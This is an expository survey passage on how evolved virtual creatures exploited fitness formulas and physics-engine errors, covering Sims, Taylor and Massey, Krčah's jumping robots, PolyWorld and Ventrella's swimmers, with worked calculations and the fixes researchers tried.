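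The argument from powers of h assumes that forces change smoothly, so it does not cover collisions, where contact forces appear suddenly. A step that spans the moment of impact can be badly wrong whatever the order of the method. Sims's tolerance for new overlaps limited the energy that such a step could add. In the jumping example, an undetected overlap of 5 centimetres could add up to 1.25 metres to the height of a jump. If the tolerance were 2 millimetres, the same formula would give a height of 2 millimetres.

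Using impulses for fast impacts and penalty springs only for slow contact further limited the energy gained from simulation errors. In a simple frictionless impact, an impulse cannot return more energy than arrived, however deep the overlap, but a penalty spring can. A part that arrives at speed v can overlap by as much as vh before the program detects the contact, so a spring of stiffness k can add up to ½k(vh)² of energy. As a fraction of the part's kinetic energy, ½mv², that maximum is kh²/m, or (ωh)², the same proportional surplus as one step of explicit Euler. The fraction is the same at any speed, but the amount of energy rises with the square of the speed, so it is small in slow contacts. Springs also suit slow contacts better because they can hold a resting foot steady, while impulses tend to make it bounce.

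Sims also checked for energy that a creature could inherit. A genotype can describe a body whose parts overlap from the start. With penalty springs, that body begins the test with energy stored in the overlap and can leap without speed or muscles. Its offspring with the same shape would start in the same state. Before the test, Sims ran a trial simulation that separated such parts or ruled the body out. This would not have stopped the self-striking jumpers, which created their overlaps during the test, but without it creatures could have jumped by an even simpler method.

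The precautions seem to have worked. Lehman and colleagues report that, once the patches were in, the creatures evolved many ways of moving that did not violate the laws of physics. Those that Sims published swam with flippers, wagged tails or wound through the water like snakes. The jumpers were simpler and less varied. This evidence comes from the winners that Sims inspected and chose to show. He did not publish a comparison between the work done by a creature's muscles and the energy it spent, which would have exposed small energy gains from simulation errors that looked like good swimming. As future work, he suggested scoring creatures by the distance they travelled per unit of energy consumed. Energy from simulation errors would inflate that score, because it would add distance without counting as consumption.

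Later simulators still had some errors of this type. For example, Cheney's soft robots drew energy from the ground by sinking into it between time steps.

*Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, a later project with creatures made of boxes, cites Sims's comment that the physics was the hardest part of his code to write and used more than 95 per cent of the processor time. It adds that he recommended using a ready-made physics library, and the project chose one called MathEngine. Sims's own code used a method devised by the roboticist Roy Featherstone, which computes the motion of a jointed body from its joint angles, so connected blocks cannot drift apart. According to the survey *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, MathEngine instead used a constraint solver, which has to keep pulling the blocks back together and can make errors in the process.

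## Taylor and Massey's creatures: evolving inside a commercial physics engine

By 1999 researchers could repeat Sims's work without writing their own physics simulator. Taylor and Massey rebuilt his system on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000, using the MathEngine physics engine, and described the work in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (2001). Both worked for the company that sold the engine, but they openly reported that some creatures scored well without swimming or crawling properly and that others broke the simulation.

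The genotype, controllers, breeding scheme, population size and run length largely followed Sims. The bodies were made of capsules (cylinders with rounded ends), because a program can check capsules for collisions much faster than blocks. Sims's controllers set the force at each joint, whereas the new ones set a target angle and a motor turned the joint towards it. Useful movements evolved much sooner with these motors.

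The engine usually advanced in fixed steps of 0.05 seconds, longer than the steps Sims's simulator typically took. Tests lasted 10 to 50 simulated seconds, and a run took four to eight hours on one PC. To save time, the program stopped a test after a third of its length if the creature had not moved. It also stopped a test halfway through if the creature had covered less than a fifth of the distance the previous generation's weakest survivor had covered in a full test.

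### Swimmers that pushed once

The simplest score was the distance a creature's centre of mass moved during the test. In water, this tended to favour creatures that gave one thrust, coasted and soon stopped. Most of the random creatures in the first generations hardly moved, so a single thrust was enough for a high rank. A second thrust would have taken the creature further, but in many runs the population never evolved one.

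The way the motors work may explain this. A constant signal swings a joint to one angle and holds it there, producing only one stroke, so the controller needs a changing signal to repeat the stroke. Taylor and Massey therefore included a setting that put more oscillators into the random controllers.

In *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, Miconi and Channon met the same obstacle on land with a later version of Sims's system that had no ready-made oscillators. Their early creatures turned each joint as far as it would go and then stopped. Scores rose quickly only after oscillation had evolved, and one of the 15 runs never produced a useful gait.

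Taylor and Massey suspected that longer tests would have favoured repeated strokes, at least in some runs. A rough calculation supports them. Their simulated water resisted each capsule with a force proportional to the square of its sideways speed. Suppose that a creature begins to coast sideways at 1 metre per second and that drag halves its speed in the first second. After t seconds it has travelled

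distance = ln(1 + t) metres,

which is 2.4 metres after 10 seconds and 3.9 metres after 50. A weak but steady paddler that averages 0.2 metres per second covers 2 metres in 10 seconds and 10 metres in 50. The short test ranks the coaster first, and the long test ranks the paddler first. Longer tests take more computing time, however, and no test is long enough to guarantee that a creature will keep moving after it ends.

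Taylor and Massey also tried Sims's remedy, which gives extra weight to movement late in the test. In the last second of a 10-second test, the coaster travels about 0.1 metres and the paddler 0.2, so the weighting should favour the paddler. This helped somewhat, but populations still got stuck on one-push swimmers fairly often.

One likely reason is that the weighting helps only if a paddler already exists. Among creatures that barely move, a coaster still comes first, even with a much lower score. The selection method may have made this worse. Taylor and Massey chose most parents by picking two creatures at random and taking the higher scorer 90 per cent of the time, whatever the margin, so shrinking the coaster's lead over a motionless rival made no difference unless the rival overtook it. The size of the lead did matter in Sims's system, because he gave survivors offspring in proportion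 to their scores.

Giving more weight to the late part of the test also meant measuring movement over several intervals, so the experimenters had to decide how to score direction. They could count movement in any direction equally, which would not reward swimming straight, or choose a single direction to count.

The drag formula also contained a possible physics exploit. It ignored movement along a capsule's length, so a straight chain of capsules moving exactly lengthwise would have met no resistance and coasted forever. The one-push swimmers did slow down, so they were not using this exploit. But many of the successful swimmers were snake-like, and the lack of lengthwise drag probably helped them.

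### Creatures that unfolded

In some runs, creatures started the test folded up and then opened out in one direction. This moved their centre of mass and raised their score, although they had only changed shape. After this trick spread in the early generations, some populations had difficulty evolving continuous movement.

For example, a chain of four 1-metre parts can be folded like a concertina so that they all lie along the same metre. Its centre of mass is then half a metre from one end of the stack. If that end stays in place while the chain opens into a straight line 4 metres long, the centre of mass ends up 2 metres from it. The creature has gained 1.5 metres, and it can't gain any more by unfolding.

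Forces between a creature's own parts cannot move its centre of mass, so unfolding works only if the creature also pushes against the water or the ground. A physical robot could do the same, so unfolding is a measurement loophole, provided the engine computed the forces correctly.

Taylor and Massey also tried other measures of position. One scored the creature by whichever body part had moved least during the test, though they do not give a separate result for it. A creature that unfolded like a concertina with one end anchored would score zero, because that end does not move. A swimmer that pushed once and then coasted would keep its full score, because all its parts move together. Giving more weight to movement late in the test would leave a different loophole, since a creature could delay its unfolding until then. Taylor and Massey conclude that, whatever the formula, creatures often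 found a way to score well without the intended behaviour.

Taylor and Massey thought a careful enough scoring formula could presumably exclude every unwanted behaviour, but they were reluctant to rely on one. They had built the system to produce creatures from a brief description of a task, and a long list of exclusions would defeat that purpose. Simple scores did sometimes produce good swimmers and crawlers. Taylor and Massey also began to test breeding in partly separate groups, to stop one early trick from taking over the whole population, but they had not tested this enough to judge whether it helped.

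### How a constraint solver can add energy

MathEngine tracked each body part separately and relied on its constraint solver to hold the parts together, so small gaps could open at the joints.

Suppose a limb's centre is half a metre from a fixed joint and the limb turns at 4 radians per second, or about two-thirds of a turn per second. The centre should follow an arc. If the engine instead moves it in a straight line for a step of 0.05 seconds, the jointed end of the limb finishes about 1 centimetre from the joint. At two turns per second, the gap is about 10 centimetres.

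MathEngine closed such gaps by Baumgarte stabilization, which adds a correction to the velocities that the solver computes. If C is the gap, h the time step and b the fraction of the gap to remove in one step, the correcting velocity is

v = bC/h.

Smith (2004), in *Open Dynamics Engine v0.5 User Guide*, describes the same fraction in a free physics engine, where it defaults to 0.2. If it is zero, the parts eventually drift apart. Smith advises against setting it to 1, because approximations inside the engine would still prevent a complete correction.

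With b at 0.2 and a step of 0.05 seconds, a 1-centimetre gap produces a correcting velocity of 0.04 metres per second, and a 10-centimetre gap produces 0.4. Kinetic energy depends on the square of the velocity, so the larger gap gives the part 100 times as much energy. The limb in the turning example only had to turn about three times as fast to open the larger gap.

Catto's *Soft Constraints* (2011) explains that this kind of correction lets the system store energy, as a spring does. The creature does no work to open a gap that appears because the engine replaced an arc with a straight line, so the correction can add energy to the system, much as a penalty spring does after a late collision check.

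The creature does not always keep this energy. As the gap in a joint closes, the solver reduces the correcting velocity, which slows the part again. If the part moves only along the line of the gap, it ends up at rest. The creature is more likely to keep some energy if the part hits something before the gap closes, or if the correction makes the part rotate in a direction the joint allows.

Contacts are riskier because they can push but not pull. MathEngine used the same correction for overlapping bodies, and once they have separated at speed bC/h, the contact can't slow them down. Some newer engines remove this surplus. According to *Integration parameters* in Rapier's documentation, the engine's solver runs extra rounds without the separating forces so that the energy they introduced doesn't stay in the simulation.

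A shorter time step also helps. Halving the step reduces the turning limb's gap to a quarter and the correcting velocity to half, so the energy falls to a quarter.

### Creatures that exploded

Taylor and Massey tried several ways to limit the forces at the joints, but creatures still sometimes evolved movements that were too violent for a 0.05-second step. Errors built up until the constraint solver could not find a solution. The engine then computed incorrect velocities, and the body parts flew off in random directions, which Taylor and Massey call exploding. Baumgarte stabilization could make such errors compound, because a fast limb opens a large gap, which then produces a fast correction, but Taylor and Massey do not single it out as the cause.

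MathEngine issued warnings when a simulation was close to failing. Taylor and Massey counted the warnings for each creature and aborted its test if there were too many. They also checked throughout the test for signs of an explosion, such as very high velocities, and aborted immediately if they found any.

Taylor and Massey report explosions as failures they caught, and they do not report an exploding creature winning a run. Without the checks, though, an explosion could have scored as distance. A real explosion would leave the centre of mass where it was, but the engine's incorrect velocities need not cancel out. If four equal parts fly off in random directions at 20 metres per second, their centre of mass typically moves at about 10 metres per second. In one second it would travel as far as the steady paddler does in 50.

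The repairs to the score would still have rewarded explosions. An explosion throws every part a long way, so even the least-moved part would score well. If it happened near the end of the test, the extra weight on late movement would make the score even higher. The checks on the simulation were therefore necessary, although they could catch only obvious failures. A creature that gained a little energy from its joints on every stroke, without triggering many warnings, would have passed.

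Ray's *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, which used the same version of MathEngine, shows that evolution could have developed such behaviour if a score had rewarded it. Ray had no fitness formula and chose the parents himself by watching the creatures move. Taylor and Massey report that he deliberately kept some whose parts flew apart and then returned to their proper places, and rejected those that never recovered. The tendency to come apart must have been at least partly heritable, or he could not have bred for it.

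Taylor and Massey found a later MathEngine release much more stable, though this is an employee's view of the company's product. They also said that every engine they had tried, including MathEngine's competitor Havok, was unstable in some situations. They expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need similar checks, because evolution would almost inevitably find the engine's weaknesses.

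### Changing the physics between tests

Fontijne (2000), at the University of Amsterdam, took a different precaution in *Rigid Body Simulation and Evolution of Virtual Creatures*. He rebuilt Sims's system on his own simulator, which gave the same result whenever a test started from the same conditions. He worried that creatures would learn to exploit an unlikely event that happened only under those conditions, so his program made small changes to gravity, friction, bounciness and the collision tolerance before each test. In some runs, it tested each creature three times and kept only the lowest score.

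This should defeat an exploit that depends on two corners meeting at one exact angle. It would help less against a reliable error, such as a limb that opens a gap whenever it swings fast, because the gap will still open if gravity changes slightly.

Fontijne also had to deal with crashes. A run involved about 30,000 simulations, so he expected any fault in the simulator to turn up eventually. If a simulation crashed or got stuck, a supervising program restarted it and gave the creature a negative score, and the creature had no offspring. To stop creatures from gaining distance by falling over, he let them drop to the floor for a few seconds before they could use their muscles. To prevent jumping, he disqualified walkers whose centre of mass rose too high.

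Walking hardly evolved, so his results give little evidence of how well the varied physics worked. To get any results, he made the creatures stronger, tilted gravity slightly towards the path he wanted them to follow and switched off collisions between their own body parts. The last change also happened to rule out the exploit in which Sims's jumpers struck themselves.

### Replications on the Open Dynamics Engine

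Smith wrote the Open Dynamics Engine partly to avoid explosions, which he says happen often in other simulators if the user is careless. He states in his guide that the engine puts speed and stability ahead of physical accuracy, and he warns against using it for quantitative engineering. An engine of this kind could make an evolutionary run look more reliable than it is, because smaller errors can still affect the scores without causing an explosion that would reveal them.

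Miconi and Channon report no explosions. They very probably used the Open Dynamics Engine, since they list two of its parameters, ERP and CFM. They do not describe checks like Taylor and Massey's, but their settings made explosions much less likely. Their time step was 0.01 seconds, a fifth of Taylor and Massey's. Each motor had a target speed of at most 4 radians per second and a cap on its force. At that maximum speed, the half-metre limb in the earlier example opens a gap of only 0.4 millimetres in one step. The program also rejected bodies in which non-neighbouring limbs overlapped.

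ERP is the fraction b in the Baumgarte formula. Miconi and Channon set it to 0.015, far below the range of 0.1 to 0.8 that Smith recommends. With their time step, a 1-centimetre gap produces a correcting velocity of 1.5 centimetres per second. The default value of 0.2 would produce 20 centimetres per second and almost 180 times the energy.

The other parameter, CFM, lets a joint give way under load. Smith's guide relates the two parameters to an ordinary damped spring, and rearranging its formulas gives a stiffness of

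k = ERP/(h × CFM).

Miconi and Channon set CFM to 0.01. If their settings applied to every joint, each had a stiffness k of 150 newtons per metre, and a limb of the maximum allowed mass, 0.8 kilograms, would hang about 5 centimetres out of its socket. The same formulas imply enough damping for the limb to return slowly without bouncing. These joints would be very hard to explode, but they are much looser than the hinges they represent.

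Miconi and Channon tested each creature for 100 simulated seconds and ignored the first eighth of that time, so that a long body could not score by falling over at the start. Even a later fall would add little to the score over such a long test.

Miconi and Channon's best creatures jumped constantly. Some, which they call bouncers, shook one or more joints very quickly and used the momentum to leap forward. Sims's early swimmers also used fast shaking to draw energy from integration errors, but the limits on motor force and speed make a similar explanation less likely here. Miconi and Channon regard the bouncers as an efficient use of momentum. They publish scores and analyse two of the neural networks, but they do not compare the energy the motors supplied with the energy of the jumps.

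Chaumont, Egli and Adami used the Open Dynamics Engine in *Evolution of Virtual Catapults* and allowed each hinge to turn about only one axis, "to ensure a maximum of stability". The engine did not simulate fluids, so they evolved no swimmers. They first repeated Sims's walking experiment and obtained many of the same gaits, then evolved creatures to throw a block as far as possible. Creatures batted the block away, kicked it or threw it overhead, and one released it halfway through a somersault.

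Throwing would be a good way to turn a joint error into a higher score. In a walker, the solver slows a part again as the joint closes, but a catapult's joint disappears when the creature lets go, so the block could keep its correcting velocity at that moment. With the default ERP and a step of 0.01 seconds, a 5-centimetre gap would add 1 metre per second to the throw. Chaumont and colleagues do not report this or any explosions, and the throws they describe have counterparts in sport.

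Taylor and Massey's program could switch between the Open Dynamics Engine and other physics engines, a feature they added to make upgrades and moves to other operating systems easier. They could have rerun the best throwers in a second engine, which would have exposed any that relied on an error peculiar to the first.

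## Krčah's jumping robots: how the measure of a jump was defeated twice

Peter Krčah, at Charles University in Prague, tried to evolve robots that jump, but his robots scored well without leaving the ground in any ordinary sense. The first to do so were towers that stood still. After he changed the score to exclude them, evolution produced poles that turned upside down. A collision error had thrown Sims's early jumpers into the air, but Krčah's robots did nothing physically impossible, so rerunning the winners in a second physics engine would not have exposed them.

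### Krčah's platform

In *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots*, Krčah (2008) set out to automate the design of robots' hardware and software. He took the general scheme for bodies and controllers from Sims. The controllers use 22 types of neuron, and one extra network, which belongs to no particular body part, can coordinate the neurons in the separate parts. The paper cites the manual of the Open Dynamics Engine, so he probably used that engine. The simulation ran only about ten times faster than real time, so he looked for a search method that needed fewer tests.

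His method extends NEAT, a 2002 algorithm for evolving neural networks. When a mutation creates a new body part, joint, neuron or connection, the program gives it a unique number, which offspring inherit. To cross two robots, the program pairs the components that have the same number, so a leg is more likely to replace the corresponding leg than an unrelated part. The program also uses this pairing to measure how much two robots differ. It groups similar robots into species whose members share their fitness, which reduces the advantage of a common design and gives an unusual body time to improve.

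A run lasted 100 generations and at most 30,000 tests, or 300 robots per generation, and took 70 minutes on seven computers. Krčah reports that the method reached a given score about twice as fast as a standard genetic algorithm. In one set of runs it needed about 16,700 tests on average, compared with 22,400 without crossover and 20,500 without species. Runs that began with random two-node graphs usually succeeded, while 93 per cent of those that began with four nodes failed.

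Jumping was one of his four tasks, along with walking, swimming and following a light. His slides for the 2008 conference talk do not define the jumping score or mention towers or upside-down poles. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which he co-authored 12 years later, is the source for both cheats.

### Towers that stood still

Krčah first scored each robot by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached during the test. This measure produced robots about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. Occasionally it also produced a tall tower that scored well without moving.

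The formula adds the height of the body to the height of the jump. If a 15-centimetre robot has its centre of gravity halfway up, the centre starts at 7.5 centimetres, and a 7-centimetre jump raises it to 14.5. A uniform tower 29 centimetres tall, less than twice the jumper's height, gets the same score without jumping. One or two mutations in the size of a block could add the extra height. Jumping twice as high, by contrast, takes twice as much muscle energy for the same weight.

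The tower would not have to be stable, because the score records the greatest height. A tower that fell over immediately would still be scored on its starting height, unless the program let it settle before measuring.

That makes it a little surprising that towers appeared only occasionally. The small starting bodies may be part of the reason. Once 15-centimetre jumpers had spread through a population, a 20-centimetre body that stood still would score only 10 centimetres and lose to them. Towers could then have evolved only if bodies became much taller quickly or kept jumping as they grew. A limit on the size of the blocks would have had a similar effect.

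### The pole that turned upside down

In the next experiments, Krčah scored each robot by the greatest height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now scored zero, because its bottom block did not rise.

Some of the new robots were nevertheless extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times higher. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long, thin, vertical pole. At the start of the test, the robot kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first. The foot swung up as the head came down, and the program recorded the foot's height as the height of a jump. If the earlier 7-centimetre jumps are the right comparison, the foot reached a little under 70 centimetres. The robot was probably about that tall, because overturning raises the foot to roughly the robot's height.

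A robot with a heavy head needs little energy for the trick. For example, suppose the robot is a pole 1 metre long that weighs 1 kilogram, with a cubic head on top that is 20 centimetres across and weighs 4 kilograms. When the robot stands on its foot, its centre of gravity is 98 centimetres above the ground. When it stands on its head, its centre of gravity is at 22 centimetres. Turning over therefore lifts the foot by 1.2 metres and still releases energy. A jump that lifted the foot as far would have to raise all 5 kilograms by 1.2 metres, which takes about 59 joules.

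The robot needs the kick because if it topples with its foot on the ground, it ends up lying flat and the foot gains no height. To turn over completely before its head lands, it has to make half a turn in about 0.4 seconds. An instantaneous, purely sideways kick of about 14 joules would be enough. The same energy put into a vertical jump would raise the robot by 28 centimetres, less than a quarter of the somersault's score.

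Sims's settling phase, which lets a body collapse before its test begins, would have removed the energy of the fall but would not have closed the loophole. A collapsed robot lies on its side, and a muscle in its neck could then lift the pole until the foot pointed straight up, in effect a headstand. In the example this takes about 6 joules, and the robot would score 1.2 metres as long as the program still tracked the foot.

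Both cheats in Krčah's experiments are measurement loopholes, since a real tower also has a high centre of gravity and a real pole with a heavy head can also tip over. Lehman and colleagues report no third formula, so there is no fix to assess. They warn readers about hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was predictable once it is known. The warning is fair here, because the second formula does what Krčah designed it to do and gives a stationary tower no score.

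### Four ways to measure a jump

Sims's 1994 score for jumping was the greatest height reached by the creature's lowest part. Presumably, this meant whichever part was lowest at each moment. Krčah's second formula instead tracked a single block, chosen at the start, for the rest of the test.

The table applies these formulas to the example robot, together with a simple correction to Krčah's first one. All scores are in centimetres.

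| What the program measures | Robot stands still | Robot falls flat, then raises its pole | Robot turns over in mid-air | Robot jumps 7 cm upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the centre of gravity | 98 | 98 | 98 | 105 |
| Height of the block that started lowest | 0 | 120 | 120 | 7 |
| Height of whichever part is lowest | 0 | 0 | about 70 | 7 |
| Rise of the centre of gravity above its starting height | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

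Under the first formula, a real jump adds only 7 centimetres to a score of 98, so there is little selection pressure for jumping rather than height. The second formula gives the upside-down robot 17 times the score of the one that jumps.

A headstand scores zero on Sims's measure because the head is then the lowest part and it is on the ground. The mid-air somersault is harder to exclude because the program keeps the highest value from the whole test, even if the robot scores zero when its head is on the floor. Halfway through the turn, the robot is horizontal and every part of it is about 70 centimetres above the ground, although its centre of gravity has only fallen since the kick. The robot scores because it lifts its foot faster than the rest of its body comes down.

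A creature with long legs could do the same by folding them. Once its feet leave the ground, its muscles can no longer affect the path of its centre of gravity, which falls by about 20 centimetres in the first fifth of a second. If the creature folds a pair of light, metre-long legs within that time, its feet end up roughly 80 centimetres above the floor. Tall creatures therefore have an advantage again, although they now also need fast muscles and good timing.

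Komosinski and Polak describe a similar evolved trick in *Evolving free-form stick ski jumpers and their neural control systems*. They bred figures made of sticks to slide down a ramp and land as far away as possible. The score was the nearest point at which any part of the figure touched the ground on landing, so, like Sims's measure, it depended on the worst-placed part. One figure, two sticks joined by a hinge, folded itself just before landing rather than jumping at the end of the ramp, so it touched the ground later and farther away. With its neural network switched off, the same body bounced backwards and lost distance.

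Folding is a fair way to gain distance, and human long jumpers also lift their feet before they land. In a test of jump height, folding would earn a creature credit for changing shape rather than for jumping higher.

EPFL's *Writing a Robogen Scenario*, a guide to a program for evolving robots, scores a race by the distance from the start to the robot's nearest part when the test ends, so falling forward does not earn a high score. Measuring at the end also excludes positions that the robot holds only for a moment. Jumping cannot be scored at the end of the test, because even a good jumper is usually back on the ground by then.

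Sims's alternative score, the average height of the lowest part, comes closer to measuring jumping. In a ten-second test, a single mid-air somersault would score only about 1.2 centimetres, while a robot that kept making 7-centimetre jumps and spent half its time in the air would score about 2.3. To match that, the pole would have to get back on its foot and somersault again.

Subtracting the starting height of the centre of gravity, as in the last row of the table, would have defeated both of the cheats used by Krčah's robots. But a robot that starts out lying down could still score without jumping, because standing up raises its centre of gravity, much as Taylor and Massey's folded creatures moved theirs by opening out.

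A stricter version would count only the rise after the last part of the body has left the ground. Standing up would then score zero, as would folding the legs, because neither gives the centre of gravity any upward speed at take-off. If that speed is v and g is the acceleration of gravity, the rise is

h = v²/(2g),

so a 7-centimetre jump needs a take-off speed of about 1.2 metres per second. Even this formula would need Sims's settling phase, since a tall body could fall, bounce and collect the height of the bounce. It would also give full marks to a creature that a collision error had launched, because no definition of a jump can correct the physics engine.

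### Watching the winners

The scores from the second set of experiments suggested a great success. The formula ruled out motionless towers, and the best robots had improved nearly tenfold. The output also showed that these robots were extremely tall, like the earlier towers, which was a clue to the problem. But a tall robot might have been a good jumper, and Krčah found out what these robots were doing only when he watched them move.

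Krčah's way of comparing algorithms would have concealed the problem. In the 2008 experiments, he set a winning score for each task and counted how many tests a search needed to reach it. A somersaulting pole that reached the winning score would have counted as a success, so an algorithm that found such poles sooner would have appeared better at evolving jumpers. This need not have affected his main result, because his algorithm also beat the standard one at walking, swimming and following a light.

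Watching only the winners takes little time. If each test lasts ten seconds, the 30,000 tests in a run would take about 83 hours to watch at normal speed. Krčah ran each configuration 30 times, and watching the 30 winners would take five minutes.

Inspection works well for a pole standing on its head, because it obviously isn't jumping. It is less reliable for a swimmer that gains a little energy from integration errors, because the movement may look normal. A second measurement can help. For the pole, a program could flag any robot whose foot has risen 120 centimetres while its centre of gravity has not risen at all.

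## PolyWorld: exploits in a world without a fitness score

Krčah's robots exploited two formulas meant to measure a good jump. An experimenter can avoid such formulas by building a world where creatures find food, breed and die, and where a trait spreads only because its carriers leave more offspring. Larry Yaeger built such a world, PolyWorld, at Apple Computer. For a while, the creatures in every population that established itself there stayed where they were born, mated, killed one another and ate the bodies. They could live this way because each newborn came with energy that its parents had not supplied.

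### Bodies, controllers and energy

Yaeger's *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld* (1994) describes a flat world with randomly growing food and, in some runs, impassable barriers. The creatures' bodies are much simpler than those of Sims's creatures. Each is a small coloured shape that slides over the ground and has no joints, so it has no gait to evolve. Its genes include ones for size, strength, top speed and lifespan.

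Evolution works mainly on the controller. Genes set the number of neurons, how densely they connect and how fast the connections change with experience. The program draws the world from the creature's position and feeds one row of pixels into the controller as vision, along with the creature's energy level and a random number. Seven output neurons control eating, mating, fighting, moving, turning, the width of the view and the brightness of a patch on the creature's front. Two creatures mate if they overlap and both mating neurons are active enough, while an attack requires only the attacker's fighting neuron to be active.

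Every action costs energy, including eating. At each time step a creature spends

E = s(c₁a₁ + … + c₇a₇ + n + d),

where a is the activity of each output neuron, from 0 to 1, and c is the price of the corresponding behaviour. The cost of running the controller is n, d is a fixed drain, and s is the creature's strength, usually between 0.5 and 2.

A creature has two stores of energy, health and food value. Activity drains both and eating refills both, but an attack reduces only health. When health reaches zero, the creature dies and turns into a piece of food that contains its remaining food value. A predator can therefore kill well-fed prey without reducing the prey's food value.

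PolyWorld does use a score at the start of many runs. Random creatures may be too inept to keep up their numbers, so the program can add new ones, some bred from the best so far. It ranks creatures by a provisional formula that rewards eating, mating, moving, living a full lifespan and dying with energy in reserve. Once births alone sustain the population, the additions stop and survival becomes the only measure. Some runs never need the provisional score, and Yaeger counts the runs that never get beyond it as failures.

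### The indolent cannibals

Yaeger named the sedentary creatures "indolent cannibals". They stayed near their parents and offspring, which gave them a constant supply of mates and of bodies to eat. In the early version of PolyWorld, parents lost no energy when they gave birth, and each newborn started with a good supply. *Polyworld Movies*, Yaeger's later web page of video clips, describes children as "an excellent energy source".

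Let G be the energy a newborn starts with, D the energy its parents give up, and C what the adults spend on mating, killing and eating. If the parents kill the newborn at once and eat the whole body, their combined gain is

G − D − C.

Yaeger does not publish the amounts, so the numbers in this table are only an illustration.

| | Births are free | Parents pay |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from eating the newborn | +100 | +100 |
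| Energy the parents gave it | 0 | −100 |
| Cost of mating | −4 | −4 |
| Cost of killing and eating | −6 | −6 |
| Parents' balance | +90 | −10 |

If giving birth takes no energy from the parents, they gain 90 units from each newborn and can repeat the cycle indefinitely. If each parent uses half a unit per time step while idle, one newborn feeds the pair for 90 steps.

Yaeger fixed this by making each parent give the newborn a fraction of its own remaining energy. A gene sets the fraction, and the newborn starts with the sum of the two contributions. D now equals G whatever the fraction is, so the pair always loses C.

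The repair prevents a pair of parents from creating energy, but one parent can still take the other's contribution. If each gives the child 50 units and one of them eats the child's whole body, the eater gains 50, minus the energy it uses in the process, and its partner loses 50. Yaeger does not report such a strategy, although he notes that two groups could differ only in how much energy they give their young, and that he had not yet looked for such a difference.

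The experimenter can also set a minimum amount of energy for any carcass, which could create energy again. If the minimum were 25 units and a newborn with 10 died, its body would contain 15 units that no creature had supplied. To avoid this, the minimum has to stay below what a newborn receives.

PolyWorld can plot a running balance of food energy,

(energy in − energy out)/(energy in + energy out),

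which should settle at zero in a world that conserves energy. Yaeger does not say whether this graph helped him find the fault. According to *Polyworld Movies*, he began to worry because he kept getting the same kind of population.

The repair mostly worked. In 1994 Yaeger reported only occasional flare-ups near the corners of the world, where creatures that steered badly tended to gather, sometimes for long periods. On the later page he writes that he still sees clusters and moving swarms, but has never again seen a static cannibal population.

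Sedentary populations still emerged when Yaeger removed the food that a dead creature leaves behind. He concluded that their main advantage was the ready supply of mates, and on the later page he describes them as lazy maters more than cannibals.

This test shows that the strategy did not need the meal, but it may still have depended on newborns receiving energy that their parents did not lose. Yaeger does not say whether parents were already giving up energy for births when he ran the test. If they were not, a newborn with 100 units that used half a unit per step could live for 200 steps without eating. PolyWorld's creatures typically had their first offspring after about 100 steps, so a crowded group could have kept up its numbers on the newborns' energy alone.

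### Joggers, edge runners and dervishes

The first population to sustain itself in PolyWorld consisted of what Yaeger calls "frenetic joggers", which ran straight ahead at full speed and always tried to eat and mate. Their world had no barriers, and a creature that crossed one edge reappeared at the opposite one, so it could keep running straight indefinitely. Food and mates were plentiful enough for the joggers to meet both by chance. They did not slow down at food to eat more of it, as Yaeger saw creatures do in later simulations. He calls the joggers' strategy adequate but not particularly interesting.

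"Edge runners" circled the boundary of the world. Once enough creatures did this, some died along the route and became food for the rest. A runner could meet mates by changing speed, turning around or stopping. In one population, creatures evolved to run for most of their lives, then stop near the end and have three or four offspring with passing runners.

The edge runners also benefited from a limit on the number of creatures, which Yaeger had set to keep the computation manageable. They bred fast enough to fill the world to this limit, and after that no pair could reproduce until a creature died. If edge runners did 95 per cent of the mating, they would take about 95 per cent of the vacant places. A creature with a better way of finding food might never pass it on.

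In another world, Yaeger made the edges deadly. The survivors, which he named "dervishes", turned constantly in circles, which kept them away from the edges but still brought them into contact with food and mates. Over time, waves of more and less aggressive behaviour spread from one group to the next.

The cannibals, joggers, edge runners and dervishes could all have lived the same way blind, although Yaeger had expected vision to be so useful that evolution would have to employ it. Some later creatures did respond to what they saw, by speeding up at the sight of something, circling food while eating it or following one another. Yaeger had changed the neural architecture by then, and he never saw the circling or following in creatures with the older networks.

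### Faults in the rules of the world

Survival was the only measure for these populations, and they did survive, so none of them cheated. Krčah's upside-down pole could score well without jumping, but a lineage cannot persist without surviving and reproducing. Removing the score therefore removes measurement loopholes, at least once the provisional formula is no longer used. The designer can still be disappointed by what evolves, as Yaeger was by creatures that did not need their eyes.

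The cannibals' free energy was closer to a physics exploit. PolyWorld was supposed to run on an energy budget, but births added energy outside it. A shorter time step would have reduced the numerical errors that gave Sims's twitching swimmers energy, but it would not have helped in PolyWorld, where the program calculated newborns' energy correctly from a faulty rule.

The joggers and edge runners did not depend on such a fault. Yaeger writes that whole species emerged both with and without various errors in his code. To get different behaviour, he had to change the world or the creatures' controllers.

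A later PolyWorld experiment shows how a score can mislead. Yaeger selected creatures for neural complexity, a statistical measure of the activity in their controllers, in a world where the food kept moving. *Polyworld Movies* reports that complexity grew to about three times the highest level in a series of runs where creatures had simply lived and bred. The creatures changed their behaviour over time but never paid much attention to the food. In another world with moving food, where Yaeger does not mention selecting for complexity, creatures learned to reach each new patch fairly quickly.

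### Ventrella's swimmers and Turk's Sticky Feet

In *Sexual Swimmers*, Ventrella (1996) removed the fitness function from a world where creatures also had to evolve bodies and ways of moving. His swimmers are jointed two-dimensional figures in a virtual pond. They find their targets by built-in rules, but their shapes and strokes evolve. Swimmers that move and turn well reach more food and mates.

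Mating in this pond transfers some of the parents' energy to their offspring, a rule that PolyWorld lacked at first. *Sexual Swimmers* lists two other ways to spend energy, staying alive and pushing against the water. All the energy comes from bits of food that appear at random, and swimmers do not eat one another, so parents cannot live off their young.

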